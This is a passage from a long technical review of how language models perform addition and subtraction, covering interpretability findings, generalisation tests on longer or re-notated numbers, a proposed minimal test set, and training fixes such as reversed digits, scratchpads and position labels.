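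The study also shows a weakness of early decoding. The plus sign became visible only at layer 37, but replacing the information about the operation at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. The model was therefore using the operation long before early decoding could detect it. The same problem affects the finding that only one of the two numbers was visible in many sums. The researchers suggest that the model treats one number as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other, but the second number may just be stored in a form that early decoding can't read.

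GPT-2 XL, tested for comparison, got 8% of the small additions right, and its attention and MLP blocks showed no clearly separate roles. Separate roles may help with arithmetic, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that.

### Symbols, words and code

Most of these studies used sums written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the problem is written as a short story or a line of Python. They tested three base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B) and ranked the neurons separately for each format.

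The lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The model added and subtracted nearly as well when averages replaced the activity of all neurons in the later MLP blocks except the shared ones. Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing the same number of random ones.

They then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction when the failed problem was in symbols. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

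Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. The repair alone shows only that the same neurons can deliver an answer in different formats. The copied activations come from layer 16 onwards, and the answer becomes readable in Llama-3-8B at layer 19, so many of these activations may contain the finished answer rather than the means of calculating it. However, the overlap in the rankings makes a shared calculation plausible.

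### How the accounts fit together

The accounts apply to different models and kinds of answer:

| Account | Models studied | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern neurons (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama-3, Pythia, GPT-J | one token |
| Digit circles (Levy and Geva) | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | mainly stored numbers; intervention on one-token answers |
| Helix and clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-3.1-8B | one token |
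| Rough and last-digit paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95, written as one token |
| Digit groups (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama-3, OLMo-2, Gemma-2-9B | one token; first digit only in Gemma |
| Carry from the tens (Baeumel and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B | first digit of three |
| Four stages (Yan) | mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | one token in the main model |
| Early decoding (Baeumel and colleagues) | GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2 XL | one token |
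| Shared neurons (Naganna and colleagues) | three Llama-3 models | one token |

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the neurons. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 will respond to results with a particular last digit, and one that reads the circle with period 100 will respond to a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues would call both of them heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call them parts of the clock. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, so they may well have described some of the same neurons.

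*Modular Arithmetic* offers a similar reconciliation. Among the neurons that best distinguished digits in Llama-3-8B, one in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. But the authors examined only a sample of neurons by eye.

The two studies of Llama-3-8B also give different figures for how many neurons take part, but both can be right because the studies selected neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer and needed only 1.5% of those in a layer. The other study selected neurons by their response to digits, and its digit groups contained about 60%. A neuron can respond to a digit without having much influence on the output.

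A more substantial disagreement is about whether the model needs to carry. If it represents numbers on a circle with period 100, 39 and 40 are neighbours, and a sum can move from one to the other without a carry. If it uses a separate circle for each digit, the tens digit has to jump from 3 to 4, so the model must work out when to carry. A model could store numbers in both ways, but whether it needed to carry would then depend on which one it used to write the answer.

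The Llama-3-8B experiment with a carry from the units gives some evidence on this. The replacement should change the units digit of 578 to 2. A model that chose the closest number to 578 with that ending would answer 582. Llama mostly favoured the equivalent of 572, which suggests that it kept the tens digit separate. Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently, and nobody has run the same test on it.

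These models clearly do more than recall memorised sums, and their calculations have considerable structure. The studies mostly left out the cases that would show whether that structure amounts to an algorithm. A method that combines rough estimates with last digits can handle nearly every sum of two small numbers and still fail on longer ones. None of these studies traced a cascading carry, although Quirke and colleagues did so in small networks trained only on arithmetic. Only the experiments on Gemma-2-9B intervened in a model that still had digits left to write.

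### What the accounts say about subtraction

Models seem to subtract with the same kinds of components that they use to add, but often with different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found pattern neurons for both operations, but for each of the four arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were unique to that operation. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B overlapped by only 9% to 20%, depending on the column. Those subtractions never needed a borrow, so they can't show how a model handles borrowing.

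Kantamneni and Tegmark tested subtraction only in the form a − 23, with a between 23 and 99. The helix raised the score of the right answer by 7.05 logits, compared with 7.45 for the full activations, so GPT-J uses the helix for these problems too, but this doesn't show that it subtracts by turning the clock backwards. GPT-NeoX-20B went through similar stages in addition and subtraction, and the minus sign became visible at layer 30.

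Yan trained a probe on the hundreds digit of additions, then applied it to subtractions. The paper reports the probe's best accuracy as 60% to 70% in the results section but nearly 90% in the discussion, so it is unclear how well the probe transfers. Naganna and colleagues could repair both addition and subtraction between formats, but for subtraction only 23.5% of the shared neurons kept exactly the same pattern labels in all three formats, compared with 53.9% for addition.

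The work behind the digit circles and the two-path account of Claude 3.5 Haiku did not examine subtraction. Baeumel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the limited lookahead they propose for addition extends to subtraction.

The subtraction experiments also left out problems with negative answers. A negative answer needs a minus sign as well as a number, so studies of one-token answers exclude it. These studies can't explain why base models omit the sign, and the sign probes described earlier are still the closest evidence on that question.

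## Judging whether correct answers carry over to unfamiliar numbers

The studies that traced calculations inside large models used short sums, mostly ones the models got right, so they don't show how the same models would handle sums unlike those in their training text. The main evidence is the models' answers to such sums. These answers are easy to misread because a sum can be unfamiliar in several ways, and each tests something different.

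| What changes | Example | What success would show | What failure could mean, other than lacking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 digits after training on 15 | the model keeps columns aligned at that length | it loses track of which digits share a column |
| Longer cascades | 555,555 + 444,445 | columns far to the right affect the first digit | it determines the carry imprecisely |
| More numbers | four numbers instead of two | it handles carries above 1 | it skips or repeats a number |
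| Negative result | 3 − 8 | it compares the numbers and writes the sign | it has the sign but leaves it out |
| Layout | 049 + 007 instead of 49 + 07 | a digit's value depends on its column | it ties each digit's role to its place in the text |
| Symbols | letters instead of digits | it can translate and then add | it mistranslates |

### Why random tests miss the hard cases

A random test set contains few long carry cascades, and only about 0.5% of random pairs of numbers below 1000 have a total within 2 of 1000, where a mistaken carry does the most damage.

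In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to sort four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 9999. The model sorted new random lists perfectly, but it got fewer than 10% right when the lists had one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Only about one random list in 57,000 is like this, so an ordinary test would almost never include one.

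Testing on a random share of the data has a related weakness, which Shintani (2026) shows for addition in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. Column addition involves only 200 possible calculations, because each of the 100 pairs of digits can occur with or without an incoming carry. Shintani took all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and set aside a random fifth for testing. A simple program that looked up column calculations from the other four fifths got every test sum right. When the test sums instead used pairs of units digits that were absent from training, the program got none right. A high score on a random split therefore shows only that a model can recombine familiar columns in a familiar format.

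### One digit too many

In October 2026, Barman and colleagues trained several language models further on 50,000 additions of numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested the models on sums of the same lengths and on slightly longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest training numbers | Up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
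|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

A constant error rate per column can't explain these collapses. At a constant rate, a model that got 94% right on numbers averaging about eight digits would still get almost 90% right at 17 digits, but Llama-3.2-1B got practically none right.

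The column labels in the last row mark which column each digit belongs to but contain no procedure for carrying, yet they raised accuracy from zero to 73% on slightly longer numbers. This suggests that much of the collapse comes from losing track of how the columns align, though even with the labels the model got two thirds of the longest sums wrong. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both representing the number and applying the rule, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

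Giving the model better information about digits did not solve the problem either. A probe could read the last digit of the sum from the ordinary version of Llama-3.2-1B only 12.7% of the time. Extra training signals about numbers raised this to 84.8%, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

### Four failures in a very small model

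Shintani's experiments separate some of these difficulties by using very small transformers. The first has one layer and represents each token with 16 numbers. Its training data contained every sum of two numbers below 100, written with leading zeros, such as 49 + 07 = 056. The data therefore included all 200 column calculations, so a missing calculation could not explain any failure on three-digit numbers.

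The model got 92% of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with one more leading zero, as in 049 + 007 = 0056, the model got 0.08% right, even though the numbers were no larger and the carries no harder. Several other ways of encoding position left accuracy near zero, but training on both layouts raised it to 44%.

The next failure was that the model had learned to treat the hundreds digit as indicating only whether the tens carry. This works when adding two numbers below 100, because the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens carry and 0 otherwise. But for 241 + 320 = 561, the model would favour 0 over 5 because the tens don't carry. It favoured the correct digit after training on sums chosen to fix this, but not after training on the same quantity of repeated old sums.

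Even then, at most 4.5% of three-digit answers were completely right. The model often got the first two digits right but combined them with the wrong last two. Extra training sums that showed the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. A control group trained on the same number of extra sums reached 31% to 42%.

In a larger, two-layer version, nearly all the remaining errors of this kind were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column sent no carry to the hundreds and too high when it did. A final set of corrective sums raised accuracy on the hardest group, problems with four-digit answers, from 66% to 82%.

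These stages depend partly on the repairs Shintani chose, and another order might have revealed other failures. The last three repairs also relied on specially chosen training sums, so the later scores don't measure how far two-digit training alone carries over. The first two results are the most useful for larger models because they show that a network can be trained on every column calculation it needs and still learn a rule that works only in the format and range of its training sums.

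### Hard carries and more numbers

Zhao and colleagues trained somewhat larger networks, with about 10 million parameters, to add two, three or four numbers below 1000. They chose versions that got more than 97% of ordinary sums right and gave them three sets of unusual sums:

| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every column passes on the largest possible carry | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
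| All numbers share their first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| The total is within 2 of a multiple of 1000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

With two numbers, sums near a multiple of 1000 produced almost 200 times as many errors as those with a carry in every column. In 999 + 999, each column produces a carry whether or not it receives one. Of the 55 digit pairs that produce a carry when they receive one, only the 10 that add up to exactly 9 depend on receiving it. Every column in 890 + 109 = 999 is such a pair. A test of carrying should therefore include many columns with sums near the threshold for carrying, which a test with many carries doesn't guarantee.

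These scores are all high, but the networks wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, so they never had to work out a carry in advance.

The networks learned to add four numbers in a different order from school arithmetic, mastering the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn the other digits. Errors during training formed a roughly bell-shaped curve around the correct total, and the curve gradually narrowed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network first picks up the strongest correlations between question and answer, then the weaker ones that depend on them.

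This describes how the networks learned, but a trained network may still use an accurate method. Quirke and colleagues' small arithmetic models also learned a rough version of the carry before an accurate one. However, a network that learns by refining an estimate could easily stop at a noisy carry like the one Wen and colleagues propose for larger models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open language models on word problems that require adding several numbers, built from 50 templates. Every model became less accurate as the researchers added up to six more terms. The models often left out a number or counted it twice. These mistakes are failures to keep track of the problem, and provide little evidence about whether a model can add the numbers it does include.

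### Help from related tasks

Training a model on one task can extend the length of the numbers it can handle in another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on additions of up to 16 digits, with all numbers written backwards. Networks trained on addition alone failed on longer numbers. The researchers also trained new networks on the same short additions together with a related task on numbers of up to 32 digits. The related task was subtraction in one version, and in another it was two parts of addition, adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur.

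The best networks could now add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although their training included no addition longer than 16. Training on copying the first of two long numbers did not have this effect, even though the questions looked just like additions. The network therefore seems to need practice at working through the columns of long numbers, because exposure to them is not enough.

The benefit was unreliable. Accuracy on the longer additions varied a great deal between networks trained on the same data from different random starting values, and it also rose and fell during training. Transfer worked best when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

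Pretraining on ordinary text can also help. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M saved at different points in pretraining and trained each one to add. Later versions did better on numbers longer than those in the addition training.

This suggests that a network can reuse part of one calculation in another, rather than learning separate patterns for each task and length. But the range of the longer task still limited the result. Such reuse also complicates any test of a large model, because its training text may contain long subtractions, tables or computer code. A correct answer to an unusually long addition therefore doesn't show that the model learned a rule from short ones.

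### Swapping the numbers

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (published at a conference in November 2025) tests three properties that addition should have. The sum shouldn't depend on the order of the numbers or on the symbols used for the digits, and accuracy shouldn't rise as the numbers get longer. The paper uses 100,000 sums of numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. The models were prompted to think step by step, so their answers are not direct.

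According to the summary, the 12 models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums, and changing the order of the two numbers affected up to 20% of pairs. The detailed counts show a higher rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which got the sum right in only one order for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs (27%). Qwen2.5-7B did so for 7,442 pairs (15%).

These figures are close to what independent mistakes would produce. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of ordinary sums right. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would get the first right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14%, of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, which got 43% right, the same calculation gives 25%. The counts therefore show little beyond the fact that the models make many mistakes.

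Repeated tests give better evidence. The researchers asked for each sum ten times, sampling tokens with some randomness. For 1,771 pairs of numbers, Llama-3.3-70B was consistently right in one order and consistently wrong in the other. An exact method based on column sums would give the same answer in both orders, since 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 are equal. A noisy version of that method might still produce these errors, because the two orders produce different activations, which could change a borderline carry.

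Transformers can learn that the order of terms doesn't matter, given enough examples. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) trained networks on abstract problems based on arithmetic with only seven numbers. Networks trained on 3,000 examples memorised them but did poorly on new problems that required swapping the terms. Those trained on 10,000 to 20,000 examples got more than 99% of such problems right.

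### What unfamiliar symbols test

The same 2025 paper reports its most dramatic result for sums in which letters replace the digits. Its summary states that accuracy fell to 7.5% or less, which is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some other models did better:

| Model | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
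| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |

The paper also reports scores for individual steps of the symbolic sums. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it answers scored 19.8% for adding the columns and 24.6% for carrying. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 4.2% and 7.1% on the same steps.

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, got a very different result. They gave four models a key matching digits to meaningless strings of letters, then a sum written in those strings. GPT-4o got 94% right, DeepSeek's R1 got 96%, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%. These sums had only three to five digits, a space separated the symbols, and an answer in ordinary digits counted as correct. The test also used only five different sums, each repeated ten times, so the exact percentages mean little. But a model unable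 to add in a new notation could not score above 90%.

Length probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Adding two 15-digit numbers in a new notation means translating 30 symbols before adding anything. A model that translated each symbol correctly 95% of the time and then added perfectly would get 21% of these sums right, compared with 66% of sums of two four-digit numbers. In one set of runs in the larger study, Qwen2.5-7B got 55% of symbolic sums right when the numbers had one to three digits and 0.4% when they had 18 to 20. Another set in the same paper shows lower scores but a similar decline.

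The familiar meaning of a symbol can also reduce accuracy. When ordinary digits stood for other digits, so that 0 might mean 1, Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% right even on the shortest numbers. De Leeuw and colleagues used words as symbols, arranged so that a sum read as a question, such as one about the capital of France. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 40%, although it always attempted the calculation. R1 has the same score there and in three other conditions, which may be a copying error, but o1 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 94% and 88%.

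Symbol tests therefore measure several abilities together, including reading a key, ignoring old associations and adding. A model that fails can't apply its addition to an arbitrary notation on request, but it may still have a general method for digits, just as a person who struggles to add in Roman numerals may add well in ordinary ones. Llama models share neurons between symbols, words and code, which suggests that some of the calculation doesn't depend on notation, at least when the notation is familiar.

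A fairer test would have the model translate the numbers first and would score the translation separately from the sum. If the model translates the numbers correctly and can add the same numbers in digits, but still gets the sum wrong, the error is in the addition.

### The argument that models learn patterns

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, distinguish a system that applies a rule to new problems of any length from one that relies on similar cases in its training data. The argument that language models belong to the second kind runs roughly as follows:

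1. The rule of addition applies in the same way to numbers of any length, in either order and in any notation.
2. A system that follows the rule should therefore keep its accuracy when these things change.
3. Language models lose accuracy, sometimes nearly all of it.
4. So they don't follow the rule, and their correct answers come from patterns in familiar sums.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the models "sophisticated pattern completion engines". But a model that predicts tokens can still use a rule to arrive at its predictions. The small networks of Quirke and colleagues only predict the next token, and some of them make no mistakes in a million additions because they have learned to work out the carries. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it argues that a model which answers a logical question correctly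 is predicting a probable sequence of tokens and not executing a rule.

Barman and colleagues offer a philosophical version of this problem, based on Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number of 57 or more. All their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the usual total when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Those sums don't determine whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. A model's training data and tests are also finite, so success on them can't establish which rule the model will follow on other numbers.

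One objection is that a model has a disposition to answer new sums in a certain way, even if no one asks it to. Barman and colleagues reply that this still leaves the question of how anyone knows the disposition is to add and not to compute quus. Kripke's own answer is that a community decides what counts as correct by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues reply that this settles which answer is right, but not what ability produces it, and that a model in a test faces only a fixed list of past judgements.

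The argument is a sound warning about test scores, but it applies to people as much as to models, so it can't show that models are worse at following rules. It also concerns what past answers can establish, whereas researchers can look inside a network for more evidence. Shintani's model is an example of the problem. "The hundreds digit is the carry" and "the hundreds digit is the sum of the hundreds" agree on every two-digit sum, and the model learned the wrong one. But researchers could discover this by testing three-digit sums and comparing the scores of the two candidate digits.

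#### People also make mistakes

The second step of the argument is too strict, because people who know how to add still make mistakes on long sums and make more in an unfamiliar notation. This is a good objection to any argument based on a gradual fall in accuracy, including the decline of commercial models on longer numbers. It may also explain part of the difficulty with symbols.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* argues that a person's accuracy should fall steadily as numbers get longer, whereas many of the models did worse at four to six digits and then better at eight to ten. This evidence is weaker than it looks because splitting numbers into three-digit tokens can make some lengths harder than slightly longer ones, as it does for GPT-5. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which splits numbers into single digits, mostly levelled off at about 79% from nine to 13 digits.

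Human error doesn't help explain the models' sudden collapses in accuracy, because a person who can add 15-digit numbers doesn't lose that ability at 16 digits, or when 49 is written as 049.

#### Direct answers limit the calculation

A model may have learned the rule but be unable to do enough computation in a single run of the network to apply it. This is consistent with many of the carry errors in direct answers. But it can't explain failures when a model is allowed to write out its working, as in the tests of swapped numbers and symbols. It also doesn't explain why accuracy collapses on numbers just longer than those in training, because one or two extra digits hardly change the computation needed in each run.

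A model that has been told a rule may not follow it, even when it writes out its steps. Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding from the right and asked them to write out every step. On five-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 right, but only 24 of those answers came with a correct sequence of steps. It presumably got most of the other 66 totals in some other way. In the 2025 paper, instructions and examples of carrying lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score for handling carries from 74% to 45%.

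#### A noisy rule can look like a shortcut

The third reply is that a model may follow a correct procedure imprecisely. This fits the close carry errors of commercial models, most of the mistakes made after the numbers are swapped, and the difficulty models have with totals near a multiple of 1000.

The test with written steps allows a rough check of whether a constant error rate per column explains the decline on longer numbers. If every column has the same risk of error and Qwen3-32B gets 90% right at five digits, it should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, right at 35 digits. It got 39%, which is within the margin of error for 100 sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, when a constant error rate predicts about 25%. Random errors may therefore be enough to explain Qwen3-32B's decline but not Llama-3.1-70B's.

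Barman and colleagues also found that a model can write the correct formula and still calculate the wrong answer. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 word problems. It got 181 of them right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the numbers covered the widest range.

Errors that always go the same way are signs of a wrong rule or habit rather than noise. For example, Shintani's model consistently put the carry in the hundreds place, and many base models leave out nearly every minus sign. The evidence doesn't support a single conclusion about all language models, and a model can easily have a general method for one part of the task and a shortcut for another.

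### A minimal set of tests

Three sets of additions can separate most of these explanations. They should use ordinary digits, and the model should answer directly. The first set consists of short cascades, such as the paired six-digit sums described earlier. The second has long numbers but no carries and no columns that add up to 9:

413,204,162,331 + 352,614,703,427 = 765,818,865,758

The third has long numbers and cascades, again in pairs that differ only in the last digit:

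413,204,162,331 + 352,795,837,669 = 766,000,000,000

413,204,162,331 + 352,795,837,668 = 765,999,999,999

If a model already handles 12-digit numbers well, the tester should use longer ones for the long numbers. The tester should also vary how many columns the carry passes through and, if the model uses three-digit tokens, choose numbers whose length is a multiple of three digits.

| Short cascades | Long, no carries | Long cascades | Likely reading |
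|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | the method works over the whole range tested |
| right | right | wrong | the model can follow a carry through only a few columns, or its small errors add up |
| right | wrong | wrong | it loses the alignment of the columns, so the test says little about long carries |
| wrong | right | wrong | it uses a short lookahead or a noisy carry estimate |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | it has several weaknesses, or the format confuses it |

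Long cascades require everything the other two sets require, so if a model passes them but fails either of the easier sets, the tester should first suspect a fault in the test.

If the chance of error is the same at each digit, doubling the length of otherwise similar sums should square the accuracy, so 90% becomes 81%. A much larger drop means something new goes wrong in the longer sums.

Three small additions cover the other kinds of change:

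- **Layout:** repeat some short sums with a leading zero in both numbers. If accuracy collapses, the model depends on the format, and the tester should look for the same problem in the long sums.
- **More numbers:** add a third number that is zero, then replace it with a real one. An error with the zero points to trouble with the longer question, since the columns still have the same totals. An error only with the real number points to the extra adding or the larger carries.
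- **Subtraction:** include the separate tests of sign and magnitude described earlier. A correct magnitude without its minus sign is no evidence against the model's method of borrowing.

Symbols are worth testing only if the model will have to work in an unfamiliar notation.

No test set can rule out a quus-like change in the model's behavior beyond the largest number in the set. A tester can reduce the risk by using earlier results to predict the scores for a few untested lengths, then testing those lengths. If the predictions hold, the tester has some reason to trust the model at lengths in between, but much less reason to trust it on numbers far longer than any tested.

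## Choosing a correction

A missed carry needs a different correction from misaligned columns or a missing minus sign. Most of the corrections come from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on small networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers have since extended them to longer numbers and longer lists of numbers.

### Writing the units first

The simplest remedy for missed carries is to have the model write the answer backwards. For 147 + 255 it writes 204, which the reader or a program turns round to get 402:

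| Column | Calculation | Digit written | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 204 |

A long cascade of carries is no harder than a single carry, because at each step the model needs only the two digits in the column and the carry from the previous column, which it can work out from its own text. Here the 0 it has just written for the tens shows that there was a carry, because without one the digit would have been 9.

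Lee et al. (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a network with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. When the digits of the answer were in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When they were reversed, accuracy rose to nearly 100% somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

They also replaced the first two digits of a reversed answer with wrong ones and let the network write the third. The third digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, as one would expect if the earlier digits supply only the carry. When answers were written in the usual order, the third digit was right only 50% of the time after the same change.

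Reversing is less suited to subtraction than to addition. The problems 525 − 456 = 69 and 325 − 456 = −131 differ only in their first digit, but the results end in 9 and 1. A model that starts with the units has to determine which number is larger before it writes the first digit, so it still needs their leading digits.

Anyone can ask an existing model for a reversed answer. One prompt in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reads "Give your answer from right to left with no separators", followed by an example. But restoring the normal digit order can introduce another error. *RevOrder* (2024), which taught pretrained models to calculate in reverse, describes a case in which the model solved an equation correctly and then failed to put the digits back in order. It is safer to have a program reorder the digits.

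Later work extended the method to longer numbers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a network first learned reversed addition on numbers of up to 16 digits from 2 million examples. It then answered sums one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and repeated this until it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

Reversing the digits may help partly because it makes the columns easier to align. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports that reversing numbers and padding them with leading zeros both help with longer sums, but that combining them works about as well as using either alone. Reversing doesn't always work. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add four numbers in reverse, using two common ways of encoding position, errors in the units digit stayed high throughout training.

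### Writing out each carry

A scratchpad is a stretch of written working that a model produces before its answer. Lee and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier research and tested a short and a detailed version. For 147 + 255 they contain roughly the following:

| Column | Short scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Units | digit 2, carry 1 | 7 + 5 + 0 = 12, digit 2, carry 1 |
| Tens | digit 0, carry 1 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, digit 0, carry 1 |
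| Hundreds | digit 4, carry 0 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, digit 4, carry 0 |

The detailed version also lists the digits still to add and the answer so far. The model then only has to copy the digits in the usual order to write 402.

The small network reached 100% with 2,000 examples of the short scratchpad or 1,000 of the detailed one, but needed more than 4,000 with reversed answers. However, a three-digit example takes 15 tokens in the reversed format, 64 with the short scratchpad and 281 with the detailed one. Even with 5,000 examples, training on reversed answers would use 75,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for the short scratchpad and 281,000 for the detailed one. The scratchpads' extra tokens also make every later answer slower and more expensive.

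Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format. These are the results for Davinci, the largest:

| Format | Tokens in a three-digit answer | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 5 | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reversed | 6 | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Short scratchpad | 41 | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 258 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Detailed steps helped the smallest version, Ada, even more. Compared with writing answers in the usual order, they raised its accuracy from 0.3% to 99.8% on addition and from 3.7% to 81.5% on subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reversed and short formats hurt subtraction because a pretrained model first has to unlearn the usual way of writing it. Having to know the sign before writing the units may also have contributed.

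The scratchpads did not solve the problem of adding numbers longer than those in training. When given 8465 + 3541, a network trained on numbers of up to three digits copied them as 846 and 351 and added those. Even when the researchers supplied every step, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

Detailed steps made it easier to extend the training. When networks that could add three-digit numbers were trained further on only four-digit sums, the one that answered in the usual order lost its ability to add shorter numbers, but the one with the detailed scratchpad kept it.

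Prompting a model to reason step by step works less well than training it on a good set of steps, at least for small models. *Don't Train It, Write It* reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B reasoned in writing, it got 15% of 15-digit sums right and none of the 20-digit sums. It could use up to 1,536 tokens, but 19 of its 20 attempts at 20-digit sums ended without an answer.

The steps also have to be small. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined written multiplications, where some steps are additions of long numbers. The errors included false and missed carries in columns that summed to 9 or 10, the same mistakes models make in direct answers.

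### Two scratchpads for subtraction

Lee and colleagues compared two detailed scratchpads for subtraction, which differ in how they handle a negative result. One subtracts column by column and finds the sign at the end. The other starts by comparing the numbers and swaps them if necessary. Here are both for 128 − 367:

| Step | Sign at the end | Comparison first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 128 is smaller, so the answer is −(367 − 128) |
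| Units | 8 − 7 = 1 | 7 − 8 + 10 = 9, borrow 1 |
| Tens | 2 − 6 + 10 = 6, borrow 1 | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Hundreds | 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Finish | −300 + 61 = −239 | −239 |

Comparing the numbers first is closer to what a pupil does, but the small network did considerably worse with it. In most of its errors, it chose the wrong number as the larger and then carried out the column steps correctly. In the other version, a one-digit subtraction in the last column determines the sign. That version still ends with a small direct calculation. For 325 − 329, this is −100 + 96 = −4, which also changes the number of digits.

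Large pretrained models might do better with the comparison. Probes could read the sign of a subtraction almost perfectly from three base models that usually left it out, so those models may be able to make the comparison easily. Writing it down would put the minus sign into the text before the answer. Lee and colleagues used only the version with the sign at the end for GPT-3, so their results don't settle this.

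Two simpler corrections to try first are switching to the model's instruction-tuned version, which usually writes the minus sign, and giving the base model solved examples with negative answers, which may be enough.

### Matching up the columns

Reversing the digits or writing out the steps doesn't help much if the model adds digits from different columns. A transformer usually gets the order of tokens from positional encodings, which are sets of numbers that mark each token's place in the text. The units digits of two numbers are at different places in the text, so ordinary encodings don't indicate that they belong to the same column.

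An early remedy was to label the digits in the text. With the numbers reversed, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, where the letter a marks the units. These labels double the length of the answer, and they are unreliable. Among networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, accuracy ranged from near perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits. *Number Cookbook* reports that the labels did not work at all for its models, though column labels helped the small Qwen model that Barman and colleagues trained.

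McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved the labels into the position codes, so they take up no text. They call these codes Abacus Embeddings. Here is 147 + 255 = 402, with every number reversed:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token** | 7 | 4 | 1 | + | 5 | 5 | 2 | = | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Code** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

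All units digits have code 1, tens digits have code 2, and so on. During training, the numbering starts at a random point between 1 and 100, so the network learns to use codes well above 20 even though its training numbers have at most 20 digits.

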